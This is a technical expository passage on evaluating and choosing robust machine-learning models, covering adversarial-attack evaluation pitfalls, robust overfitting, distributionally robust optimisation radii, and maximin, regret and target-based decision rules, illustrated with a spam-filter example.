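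Li and colleagues trained the model ten times at each of several settings, and counted a run as masked if accuracy was at least 8 points higher under the gradient attack than under the gradient-free attack. With a trade-off weight of 1, every run was masked. With a weight of 3, between none and all ten of the runs were masked, depending on the learning rate and batch size. With a weight of 6, at most one run in ten was masked at any setting. A designer who lowers this weight to protect clean accuracy is therefore more likely to produce networks whose robustness a gradient attack overstates.

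### How researchers test robustness now

Stronger standard tests have made this mistake easier to avoid. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for image classifiers. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers had broken more than 50 published defences with attacks tailored to each. In response, public leaderboards adopted a fixed set of attacks and excluded defences that are hard to evaluate, such as those with random components.

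A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses. Mura and colleagues tuned their attack separately to each of 12 models from RobustBench. On 10 of them, it lowered accuracy more than a strong standard gradient attack did, although the standard attack is only one part of AutoAttack. They add that many evaluations still run attacks with default settings, which can overstate robustness. Attack implementations also vary in strength, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) ranks them publicly to help researchers choose. Attacks may also be overfitted to the models used to develop them. *RobustBench* (2020) raised this concern because so many researchers had tested new attacks on the same two publicly available defences.

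Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judge that robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They consider large language models harder to test, partly because researchers almost always let the attacker write any input. Without a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, there is no attack budget to plot a robustness curve against.

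### Robustness that fades during training

Even a strong attack gives a misleading S if the designer measures S on the training data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training hurts performance on new images, which long training seldom does in ordinary deep learning. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, the test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

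Ordinary validation solves this problem. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the version of the network that made the fewest errors on them. This network, which was smaller than the one above, had an error of 46.9% on attacked test images, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on those test images. They also tried penalties on the weights and several ways of altering or adding training images. None of these worked better alone than stopping training early, but combining early stopping with many extra images lowered the error to 40.2%.

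The effect had also distorted comparisons between training methods. Researchers regarded TRADES as a substantial advance because of its reported error of 43.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but that figure came from a model saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Standard adversarial training matched the reported TRADES result once they stopped it early too.

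### Attackers who favour different settings

Held-out images cannot correct an S that covers the wrong attacker. The opposite effects of the learning rate that Zimmer and Karame found in a single network were even larger in a group of three networks that each trained on a separate third of CIFAR-10 and pooled their outputs. Lowering the rate raised accuracy under substitute-based attack by up to 64 percentage points, and raising it added up to 28 under query attack:

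| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under substitute-based attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% | 2% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.008 | 90% | 38% | 35% |
| 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.0001 | 75% | 62% | 20% |

The best rate is 0.001 under the substitute-based attack and 0.1 under the query attack. Judging each rate by the lower of its two accuracies makes 0.008 the best choice, with clean accuracy only two points lower than at 0.1.

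The size of the effect depends on the data. On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the substitute-based attack from 11% to 20% but reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 47%, a loss few designers would accept for that gain.

### Attacks that nobody trained for

Attackers may also change inputs in ways the designer never simulated. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and tested them with eight types of attack. Six served as unforeseen attacks, including warped images and simulated fog and snow that the attacker arranges to do the most harm.

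The score for each attack is the network's average accuracy over six attack budgets, as a percentage of the average that adversarial training against that attack can achieve. A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained against that attack. The networks in the table were trained against attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount, measured on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

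| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Score against the same type of attack | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A designer who considered only the familiar attack would choose a radius of 16. A radius of 4 gives better protection against the unforeseen attacks and 9.4 points more clean accuracy. Increasing the radius beyond 4 improves protection against the familiar attack but weakens it against the others.

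Adversarial training still helped somewhat against unforeseen attacks, since even a radius of 32 more than doubled the score against them. The conflict also does not always arise. When Kang and colleagues limited the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, the familiar and unforeseen scores peaked at the same training radius, reaching 88.5 and 50.7.

Later work has not closed the gap. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* reviews methods that train against several attacks, redesign the training objective or use larger models, and finds that their gains are limited. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests models on 12 types of attack and on common image corruptions. It cites earlier evidence that, for models trained from scratch, resistance to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with resistance to natural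 shifts. A hospital worried about a new scanner should therefore not rely on an S estimated from simulated corruptions.

### Changes that real attackers would not make

Gilmer and colleagues question whether the usual simulations resemble any real threat. In most papers on defending image classifiers, the attacker starts with a random image and can make only tiny changes to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright detector, because their viewers will put up with it. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt the value of a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs. Choosing a model by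 A + λS can lead to this trade.

They mainly criticize research on images. They exempt some earlier work on spam and malware, where attackers have an obvious motive and researchers gave realistic reasons for the limits they placed on attacks. But they find it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves to a few changes in the features that a detector happens to use. This objection also applies to the attack budgets in the Drebin experiment, although its simulation included some of the limits on how an app can be changed.

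Spammers have used attacks that a simulation of changed words does not cover. Biggio and Roli describe how, in 2005, spammers began to put their messages inside attached images. Even a text filter that could withstand any number of changed words could not have read those messages.

A simulation can also make S too low. Suppose a detector relies on an app's request for permission to send text messages, and the simulated attacker deletes the request. Real malware that sends expensive messages would stop working without that request. The detector would get a low S for using a feature that is hard for real attackers to change, and the designer might replace it with a detector that is easier to fool in practice.

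Assuming an attacker with full knowledge can have a similar effect. If real spammers knew less about the filter, accuracy under attack in the running example might be 80% for "none" and 90% for "medium", rather than 30% and 70%. "Medium" would then gain 10 points under attack instead of 40, and would justify losing one point of clean accuracy only if p exceeded about 9%, rather than 2.4%. A designer who relied on the pessimistic figures would choose "medium" when p was between these two thresholds, even though "none" would be better.

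Rando and colleagues defend tests with small input changes on the grounds that passing them is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness, and that they let researchers compare methods. This is a good reason to report the result, but a weaker reason to give up clean accuracy to improve it, unless someone can name an attacker who would stay within those limits.

### Several attacks, held-out attacks and certified bounds

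Testing with several attacks reduces the risk that S reflects the failure of one of them, but the results can be combined in different ways. Suppose two attacks each get a different 30% of spam past a filter. The filter's average detection rate under attack is 70%, but it catches only 40% of the spam under both attacks. If the same spammer could use both as search methods, 40% is the right figure, and AutoAttack combines its attacks this way. If the attacks represent separate groups of spammers, the designer should average the two rates, weighted by how much spam each group sends.

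Designers can also divide attacks as they divide emails, using some for training, some for choosing between models, and the rest only for the final estimate. For this reason, Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six attacks. But held-out attacks are the ones researchers happened to think of, unlike held-out emails, which are a random sample from the same population as the rest of the archive. A good score on held-out attacks is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees that it estimates performance against the next attack.

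Certification avoids the problem of failed searches by proving that no change within the budget can alter the label. For the malware detector with capped weights, the limit on how far the score can drop is a simple certificate. For neural networks, Rice and colleagues list exact methods, which check every possibility, and faster methods, which give looser guarantees. They note that these methods do not always scale to large networks.

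A certificate gives a minimum for S and an attack gives a maximum, and sometimes these bounds are enough to choose a level. Suppose that in the running example the designer can certify 55% accuracy under attack for "medium" and 60% for "strong", while the strongest attacks reduce their accuracy to 70% and 85%. With λ = 0.1, "medium" scores at least 96 + 5.5 = 101.5. "Strong" scores at most 100.5 and "none" at most 100, so "medium" is the best choice whatever the true values are. With λ = 0.5, "medium" scores between 123.5 and 131 and "strong" between 122 and 134.5, so the designer needs a stronger attack or a tighter certificate to choose between them.

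The guarantee covers only the changes the attacker is assumed to make. For example, a certificate against changed words would not have helped against spam in images.

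## Choosing how large a shift to guard against

A designer can only simulate attacks that someone has thought of, and many changes in data have no attacker behind them. A hospital may expect its patients to change over the next five years without being able to say how. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) requires less detail. The analyst states only how far the distribution of future cases may lie from that of the collected data. Training then looks for the model with the smallest average loss under the worst distribution within that distance:

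$$\min_f\;\max_{Q:\;d(Q,\hat P)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here P̂ is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n collected cases a probability of 1/n, and d measures the distance between two distributions. The distributions Q within distance r of P̂ make up the uncertainty set, and r is its radius. At r = 0 the formula describes ordinary training.

### Two kinds of distance

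The Wasserstein distance is the least average movement that turns one distribution into another. If spammers change five words per email in 10% of emails, the distribution moves by at most 0.5 words per email. A radius of 0.5 would also let them change 50 words per email in 1% of emails, or one word per email in half of all emails. The analyst therefore has to forecast only the product of how common and how large the changes will be, not each separately. The maximum in the formula corresponds to the most harmful combination.

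A divergence compares how probable each case is under the two distributions. A common choice is the relative entropy,

$$D(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_z Q(z)\,\ln\frac{Q(z)}{\hat P(z)}$$

where z runs over the possible cases. For the firm with the Madrid office, where Spanish mail grows from 10% to 50% of the total, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. Every distribution in such a set is a reweighted version of the archive, with some emails more common and others rarer. An email that never occurred in the archive has probability zero there, so any distribution that includes it is infinitely far away. This set can represent a new mix of familiar mail but not a spelling that no spammer has used before. A Wasserstein set can contain both.

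### Sampling error and real shift

The radius may have to cover two gaps. For the Wasserstein distance,

$$d(\hat P,P_{\mathrm{use}})\;\le\;d(\hat P,P_D)+d(P_D,P_{\mathrm{use}})$$

The distance from P̂ to P_D is sampling error, and the distance from P_D to P_use is real shift. Suppose a sample of 1,000 emails lies 0.4 words from its population and the real shift is 0.5 words. A radius of 0.9 then covers both. If sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 100,000 emails reduce it to 0.04, and a radius of 0.54 is enough. More data doesn't reduce the real shift, so the necessary radius never falls below 0.5.

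Cross-validation can help an analyst choose a radius for sampling error but not for real shift, because every fold comes from P_D.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. This makes DRO a remedy for overfitting rather than a protection against real shift. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat overfitting and shift as separate problems. They look for a threshold that a future score will stay below with a chosen probability. They need only the collected scores and a confidence level unless the data shifts, in which case they also need a known upper limit on the size of the shift.

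For real shift, Li and colleagues derive a bound that shows what the radius trades off. Let D be the Wasserstein distance from P_D to P_use, and L the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. Then, with high probability,

$$\text{excess loss in use}\;\le\;L\cdot\max(0,\,D-r)+\Lambda_r+\text{terms that do not depend on }r$$

The excess is measured against the best possible model for P_use. The term Λ_r is the amount that caution adds to the excess, and it grows with the radius r. Increasing r up to D reduces the uncovered part of the shift, but going beyond D only increases Λ_r. The analyst therefore needs an estimate of D, which the collected sample doesn't provide.

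The same radius can also make decisions much more cautious in one problem than in another. In a small example from the same paper, a decision x between 0 and 1 has a loss of |1 − xz|, and z equals 1 in all the collected data. The worst average loss within radius r is 1 − x + xr, so the best choice is x = 1 when r is below 1 and x = 0 when r is above 1. Radii of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore lead to the same decision as no robustness. Plotting how the decision changes with r is useful before debating what r should be.

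### Radii from a confidence level

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, choose the radius by a statistical criterion. Their main example is the square-root lasso, a form of linear regression that adds c times the sum of the absolute coefficients to the root-mean-square error. They prove that this is the same as DRO with a Wasserstein-type distance and a radius of c². As with the support vector machine, a penalty turns out to be a budget for disturbances. They set the budget as follows:

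1. Choose a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. For a given radius, collect every set of coefficients that would be the best choice under at least one distribution in the uncertainty set.
3. Find the smallest radius for which this collection contains the true coefficients with 95% probability.

The uncertainty set doesn't need to contain the true distribution, only some distribution with the same best coefficients, so a smaller radius will do. For d predictors and confidence 1 − α, the rule leads to

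$$c=\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1-\alpha/(2d)\big)}{\sqrt n}$$

under standard regularity conditions. With 10 predictors and 95% confidence, c is 0.24 for 1,000 cases and 0.024 for 100,000. General results that make the set contain the whole true distribution are much more demanding in high dimensions, because they let the radius shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/d). In 10 dimensions, collecting a hundred times as much data would reduce the radius by only 37%.

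In tests on simulated and real data, the rule performed about as well as cross-validation and did not require repeated training. The similar performance is expected, since both methods address sampling error. The formula includes the number of cases, the number of predictors and the confidence level, but has no term for how future data may differ. *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (2019) also uses radii that shrink as a power of the sample size.

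The same kind of rule exists for divergences. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes two radii in current use for data that fall into K categories. The first uses a large-sample result, that 2n times the relative entropy between sample and population follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For 1,000 emails in two languages and 95% confidence, this gives a radius of 3.84/2,000, or about 0.0019. The second comes from a bound that holds for every sample size, and gives about 0.017. The Madrid office changes the mix of languages by a relative entropy of 0.51, which is 30 times the larger radius and more than 200 times the smaller one. For either radius, "95% confidence" is correct for the archive, but next year's mail would lie far outside the set.

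### Tuning the radius by resampling

In most applications, analysts cross-validate the radius instead of deriving it, according to Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026) in *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. This can be slow, because a DRO problem may be hard to solve even once, and testing 20 candidate radii with five folds means solving it 100 times.

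Their shortcut uses only the two ends of the scale. One end is the decision with the best average result on the data, which is the DRO solution at r = 0. The other is the decision that does best against the single worst outcome considered possible, which corresponds to an unlimited radius. The analyst mixes the two,

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_{\text{average}}+t\,x_{\text{worst case}}$$

and cross-validates t between 0 and 1. The worst-case decision doesn't depend on the sample, so the analyst computes it once. Only the easier average-case decision needs recomputing for each fold and for the final sample.

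The team tested this on two problems: deciding how much of several products to stock before demand is known, and scheduling appointments of uncertain length. In the stocking problem, the shortcut achieved 85% to 110% of full DRO's improvement over the average-case decision, compared with 45% to 70% in the scheduling problem. Tuning takes far less computation with the shortcut, but if demand is about to double, none of the cross-validation folds will reflect that.

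Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, suggest looking at more than the average result. They study decisions that earn a reward, and show that a little robustness greatly reduces the variance of the reward on new data but hardly affects its mean. This happens because the ordinary decision already maximises the mean. The mean is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small step away from that decision barely lowers it, while the variance usually changes in proportion to the step.

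For example, suppose a decision x has a mean reward of 10 − (x − 1)² and a variance of x². The ordinary decision, x = 1, has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. A slightly more cautious decision, x = 0.95, lowers the mean by 0.0025, or 0.025%, and the variance by almost 10%.

Gotoh and colleagues therefore plot the mean against the variance for a range of radii and choose a point on the frontier. They approximate the frontier with the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing cases from the collected data with replacement.

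This rule has some bearing on real shift, because the variance also measures how sensitive the expected reward is to a wrong model. For a small relative entropy r, the worst expected reward is approximately

$$\text{mean}-\sqrt{2\,r\cdot\text{variance}}$$

A shift of 0.02 could therefore lower the reward by about 0.20 for the ordinary decision and about 0.19 for the cautious one. The bootstrap can estimate the mean and the variance, but not the size of the coming shift. The analyst still has to decide how much reward to give up for lower sensitivity, much as a designer caps the loss of clean accuracy.

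### Checking the radius against realised losses

Actual losses should seldom exceed the worst-case loss that DRO minimises. An analyst can therefore adjust the radius until a target share of held-out losses falls below it. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses a target of 90%.

They centre the uncertainty set on a predictive model instead of the raw data, which adds a third gap for the radius to cover. If the model always predicts a bell curve but real power outages include a few extremely long ones, more data will only make the fit of the wrong curve more precise. However large the sample, the radius must be at least the distance between the best-fitting curve and the true distribution. To reduce this distance, they first compare predicted probabilities with outcomes in held-out data and shift the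 whole uncertainty set to correct the predictions. They then set a smaller radius.

A test of this approach used outage records from an electric utility in Indianapolis. The original model used data from 2014 to 2016, and monthly decisions began in January 2017. Each month, the analysts reset the radius using the previous 12 months of data. Standard DRO around the original model grew more conservative over the years. Retraining the model helped, but correcting its predictions led to lower and steadier losses over most of the period, including for severe outages. In a simulation with a simple shift in the average, retraining did as well as correction once the sample was large.

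The twelve-month window covers sampling error, model error and whatever shift occurred in the past year. To apply it to the next month, the analyst has to assume that losses will exceed the forecast about as often as they did recently. This is reasonable when the weather or equipment changes slowly, but it gives no protection against the first month of a new kind of shift.

The radius can also vary with current conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to predict a suitable radius each day for a portfolio of 20 large US companies. The radius rose in volatile markets and fell in calm ones. Over 515 test days, the portfolio earned 26.3% a year with an average radius of 24.3, while one with a fixed radius of 35.4 earned 27.5%. The predicted radius covered only 75.5% of outcomes, against a target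 of 90%. Guo attributes the shortfall to training that also rewarded good returns and a small radius. Without the part of the training that calibrates the radius, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money. This method instead assumes that the relationship between market conditions and forecast errors stays the same.

### Following a shift that has begun

If recent data already show the change, the analyst can choose the radius on a validation set weighted towards them. Long (2025) does so for investment portfolios in *Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios*. The investor wants the highest expected return, subject to a limit on the average loss in the worst 5% of periods. The procedure is:

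1. Compute the best portfolio for each of a range of radii.
2. Train a classifier to tell recent validation data from older data, and use its answers as importance weights, so that the validation set resembles the recent past.
3. Estimate each portfolio's weighted tail loss, with an upper confidence limit that allows for correlation over time and for the number of portfolios compared.
4. Add a safety margin for the radius, and keep the least conservative portfolio that stays within the investor's limit. If the weights leave too few effective observations, choose none.

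In a simulation with eight assets, the shift lowered the average return, made returns 1.7 times as volatile and strengthened their correlation over time. The weighted procedure met the limit in 90% of 1,000 runs, compared with 28% for a version that assumed independent data from one distribution.

That comparison overstates the difference, because the test adds a safety margin based on the radius each method chose. The version without weights chose a larger radius on average, 0.016 instead of 0.010, and so faced a stricter test. Its average tail loss on the shifted data was lower, 0.041 against 0.046, though it earned less. Importance-weighted cross-validation with the same weights also met the limit in 90% of runs, but took 190 seconds per run instead of 11. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving the centre of the uncertainty set towards recent data, rather than from a better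 rule for choosing its radius.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) try to estimate the size of future shifts from data. Their method predicts a set of labels that should contain the right one with a stated probability, and enlarges the set to allow for the expected shift. They prove that their estimators are consistent and test them on large image collections, including ImageNet-V2 and a re-creation of CIFAR-10.

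This approach addresses real shift directly, but it requires the collected data to be related to the future shift. For example, if a model's performance varies widely between groups of patients at one hospital, an analyst might expect similar variation at the next hospital. The approach suits re-created image collections, because the new photographs resemble the old ones. But when a spammer invents a new kind of message, the collected data contain no sign of it.

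### Alternatives that past data cannot rule out

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed another way to limit the set, for decision-makers such as central banks that distrust their own models. They ask how easily someone could tell each alternative model from the baseline using the available data. For a baseline A and an alternative B, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Assume that A is true, and find the probability that the data nevertheless fit B better.
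2. Assume that B is true, and find the probability that the data fit A better.
3. Average the two. This is the detection error probability.

The detection error probability is 50% if the data cannot distinguish the models at all, and close to zero if the data almost always distinguish them. The decision-maker guards only against alternatives for which this probability is above some minimum, such as 10%.

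As an example, take n weekly readings of the average number of links in a spam email, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. The baseline has a mean of μ and the alternative a mean of μ + δ. The data fit the alternative better whenever their average lies above the midpoint, μ + δ/2. Since the average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, both errors have the same probability:

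$$\text{detection error probability}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n\,\delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Setting this to 10% gives δ = 2.56σ/√n, and setting it to 20% gives 1.68σ/√n. With σ equal to one link, the largest admissible changes are:

| Weeks of data | Minimum of 10% | Minimum of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.71 links | 0.47 links |
| 52 | 0.36 links | 0.23 links |
| 520 | 0.11 links | 0.07 links |

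The relative entropy between the two models for a single reading is δ²/(2σ²), so a minimum of 10% corresponds to a radius of about 3.3/n, which shrinks at the same rate as the chi-square radius. The rule covers sampling error, where a different model may have been true all along without anyone noticing, rather than real shift.

The spam filter shows how much this matters. Suppose that the firm's archive contains 10,000 emails and no attacks, and that attacked emails are easy to recognise afterwards. The baseline is an attack probability of zero, and the alternative is p. If the baseline is true, the archive will contain no attacks and the firm will correctly choose the baseline. If the alternative is true, the firm will be wrong only if no attack happens to occur, so the detection error probability is

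$$\tfrac12\,(1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

This stays above 10% only for p below about 0.016%. "Medium" protection becomes worthwhile at 2.4%, so the rule selects "none". The rule would allow for an attack probability of 2.4% only if the archive contained 65 emails or fewer. A firm with 65 emails would therefore choose more protection than a firm with 10,000, even if both faced the same spammers next year.

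This rule is sensible for a central bank that fears its model of the economy was never quite right, because longer records justify more trust. It is a poor guide to attacks that haven't started yet. If spammers suddenly switched to putting their messages in images, the change would be obvious in the data, so the rule would exclude it from the shifts to guard against.

### When shape matters more than size

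An uncertainty set can be large and still make no difference to the choice of model. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let e be a model's ordinary error rate and consider the event that the model makes a mistake. Within a distance r, the probability of this event can rise by at most r. The worst distribution achieves this by moving a share r of all cases from ones that the model gets right to one that it gets wrong. As long as every model is wrong about something,

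$$\text{worst-case error}=\min(e+r,\;1)$$

The radius adds the same amount to every model's error, so the ranking doesn't change until errors reach 100%. The table applies this to the running example with r = 20%. It also shows a narrower set, in which up to 20% of emails arrive under the attack the designer simulated.

| Protection | Ordinary error | Worst case in the total variation set | Worst case with up to 20% attacked |
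|---|---|---|---|
| None | **3%** | **23%** | 16.4% |
| Medium | 4% | 24% | **9.2%** |
| Strong | 8% | 28% | 9.4% |

The total variation set contains every distribution in the narrower set. Widening the set changes the choice from "medium" back to "none", because the wider set also includes, for each filter, a distribution tailored to make that filter fail badly. These worst cases hide the real differences between the filters.

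Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for a broad family of divergences in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* When the loss is the error rate, a classifier with a lower ordinary error never has a higher worst-case error, so ordinary training already finds a robust optimum. They recommend using knowledge about the structure of the shift to define the set. The result doesn't apply to every loss. An analyst who uses a smoother loss, or a Wasserstein set that limits how far emails can move, may well get a different ranking of classifiers.

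In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) refine the shape of Wasserstein sets. With a single radius, the worst-case distribution can concentrate all of its shift in one region, for example by changing only invoices. Papagoudis and Boskos instead divide the possible cases into regions and limit the shift in each one separately. To compare the two kinds of set fairly, they adjust both to contain the true distribution equally often over a chosen class of distributions. In their simulations, the local limits could lead to better decisions.

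They argue that sampling error tends to spread over all regions, so a distribution that differs from the data in only one region is unlikely to have produced them. But a spammer may well target only invoices, and equal local budgets would exclude much of that attack. If the firm knows that invoices are the likely target, it can give them a larger budget than other mail. This requires knowing the shift's direction, which is often easier to know than its size. Li and colleagues find that DRO works best when the size is known and the direction is not. In the opposite case, fixing a target for the loss instead of a radius can do better.

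### Evidence from real tables

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested robust methods on real shifts in tabular data, where each row is a person or event. The data covered income, health insurance, moving house, traffic accidents and taxi trips. They trained each model on data from one state, city or year and tested it on another. They compared 22 methods, including DRO, ensembles of decision trees and methods for unbalanced data, in more than 86,000 configurations.

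DRO's results were disappointing. Its performance varied a lot with its settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to the next. In an expanded version from August 2025, covering 45 methods and 172 pairs of distributions, Liu and colleagues report that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that model type and tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

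These tests measure accuracy on one actual target at a time, while DRO is meant to protect against the worst distribution in its set, which the target rarely is. A method can provide that protection and still score worse than other methods in these tests. But a user who gives up some ordinary accuracy for robustness will want some benefit under the shifts that occur in practice.

The kind of shift is a likely explanation. In the 2023 study, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points for 169 pairs of source and target. For 87% of these pairs, a change in P(y | x) accounted for more than half of the loss. Such a change means that people with the same recorded features had different outcomes in different places. The team suspects that missing features are the cause. A general-purpose uncertainty set protects against many changes, few of which resemble the one that occurs, and a larger radius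 mostly adds more irrelevant ones.

Such shifts also weaken the case for ordinary validation. In a simulated covariate shift from young Californians to older ones, accuracy before and after the shift fit a line with an R² of 0.84. In a shift from California to Puerto Rico, where a change in P(y | x) dominated, the R² was only 0.19.

More recent models have not closed the gap. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results on five tabular benchmarks. XGBoost, a popular ensemble of decision trees, scored 72.9 on average and 46.0 on the worst subgroup. TabICL, a model pretrained on many tables, scored 73.6 on average and 47.5 on the worst subgroup, which was about 1.5 points better than XGBoost but still 26 points below TabICL's own average.

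Knowing the cause of a shift can help much more. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, a loss of 10.3 points. Adding a feature for how well each person speaks English reduced the loss to 2.1 points, with accuracy of 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. The team describes the example as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and an analyst would have to suspect that language matters before collecting the feature. The team also found that even a small labelled validation set from the new location was very useful, and recommends that practitioners consider better data before a more robust algorithm.

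## Worst case, regret and performance targets

A designer who does not trust any single forecast of the attack probability p can state a range for it instead, or an accuracy that the filter must reach. In the running example, each filter's accuracy in use, in percent, is a straight line in p:

$$\text{none: }97-67p\qquad\text{medium: }96-26p\qquad\text{strong: }92-7p$$

### The best worst case

The maximin rule picks the filter whose lowest accuracy over the range is highest:

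$$\max_h\;\min_{0\le p\le p_{\max}}\big[(1-p)A_h+pS_h\big]$$

Here A_h and S_h are the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack at protection level h, and p_max is the largest attack probability considered possible. If p can be as high as 1, the lowest accuracies for the three levels are 30%, 70% and 85%, so the rule gives "strong". If p is at most 0.2, the lowest accuracies are 83.6%, 90.8% and 90.6%, so the rule gives "medium".

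All three lines fall as p rises, so the worst case is always p_max. A designer using maximin therefore chooses the same filter as one who is sure that p will equal p_max, and the choice changes at the same thresholds, 2.4% and 21%. Setting p_max to 1 leads to the filter that suits an attack on every email, though a designer may do it to avoid guessing. If only 1% of emails turn out to be under attack, that choice lowers accuracy by more than four points.

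Simulations in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) show a similar drawback to robustness. They compare an ordinary decision rule, which treats the estimated model as correct, with two robust rules, which prepare for the worst distribution in an uncertainty set. One rule uses a set with a confidence level of 0.50, and the other uses a larger set with a level of 0.95. The true process was then made to follow the worst-case distribution from sets of varying levels. Even then, the ordinary rule did better than the 0.50 rule up to a level of about 0.2, and better than the 0.95 rule up to about 0.5.

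### The smallest regret

A filter's regret at a given p is the accuracy it loses compared with the best filter for that p. Minimax regret picks the filter whose largest regret is smallest. Only the two ends of the range of p need checking, because regret is a convex function of p and so is largest at one end. It is convex because the best accuracy at each p is the highest of several straight lines, and subtracting the filter's own straight line keeps it convex.

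| Protection | Largest regret if p can reach 1 | Largest regret if p is at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 points | 7.2 points |
| Medium | 15 points | **1 point** |
| Strong | **5 points** | 5 points |

The choice again moves from "strong" to "medium" when the range shrinks. Under regret, the choice is "none" for a p_max up to 4.9%, "medium" up to 47% and "strong" above that. These switches to stronger protection happen at a higher p_max than under maximin, because regret also includes the points lost to protection when no attack comes. For someone who thinks p could be anywhere between 0 and 40%, regret seems the more sensible compromise.

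Unlike maximin, minimax regret has the drawback that an option nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose that p is at most 50%. The largest regret is 5.5 points for "medium" and 5 for "strong", so the rule picks "strong". Now add a filter with 99% clean accuracy that gets every attacked email wrong. Its largest regret is 39 points, but it raises the best accuracy at p = 0 from 97% to 99%. This increases the largest regret of "strong" to 7 points and leaves that of "medium" at 5.5, so the rule now picks "medium".

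Both rules depend on the range. Ma, Lu and Long (2026) make the same point in *From Optimization to Satisficing* about a seller who does not know what buyers would pay. Maximin revenue, minimax regret and a variant that compares revenues by their ratio all require the seller to calibrate an uncertainty set, and the results are highly sensitive to that set.

### A required accuracy

The designer can also fix the accuracy τ that the filter must reach and pick the filter that still reaches it at the highest attack probability. Solving (1 − p)A + pS = τ for p gives

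$$p_h(\tau)=\frac{A_h-\tau}{A_h-S_h}$$

| Protection | Target 90% | Target 93% | Target 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.060 | **0.015** |
| Medium | 0.231 | **0.115** | 0 |
| Strong | **0.286** | fails | fails |

The best choice is "strong" for targets below about 90.5%, "medium" from there to about 95.4%, and "none" above that. The calculation doesn't require a range of p, but each target implies one. With a target of 90%, "strong" meets it up to p = 0.286. Maximin with p_max = 0.286 also gives "strong", with a worst-case accuracy of exactly 90%.

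A firm may know that its help desk can handle mistakes on one email in ten, but have no comparable basis for setting p_max.

However, accuracy above the target doesn't affect the choice under this rule. At p = 5%, "medium" classifies 94.7% of emails correctly and "strong" 91.7%. Both meet a target of 90%, but the rule selects "strong" because it could withstand a heavier attack.

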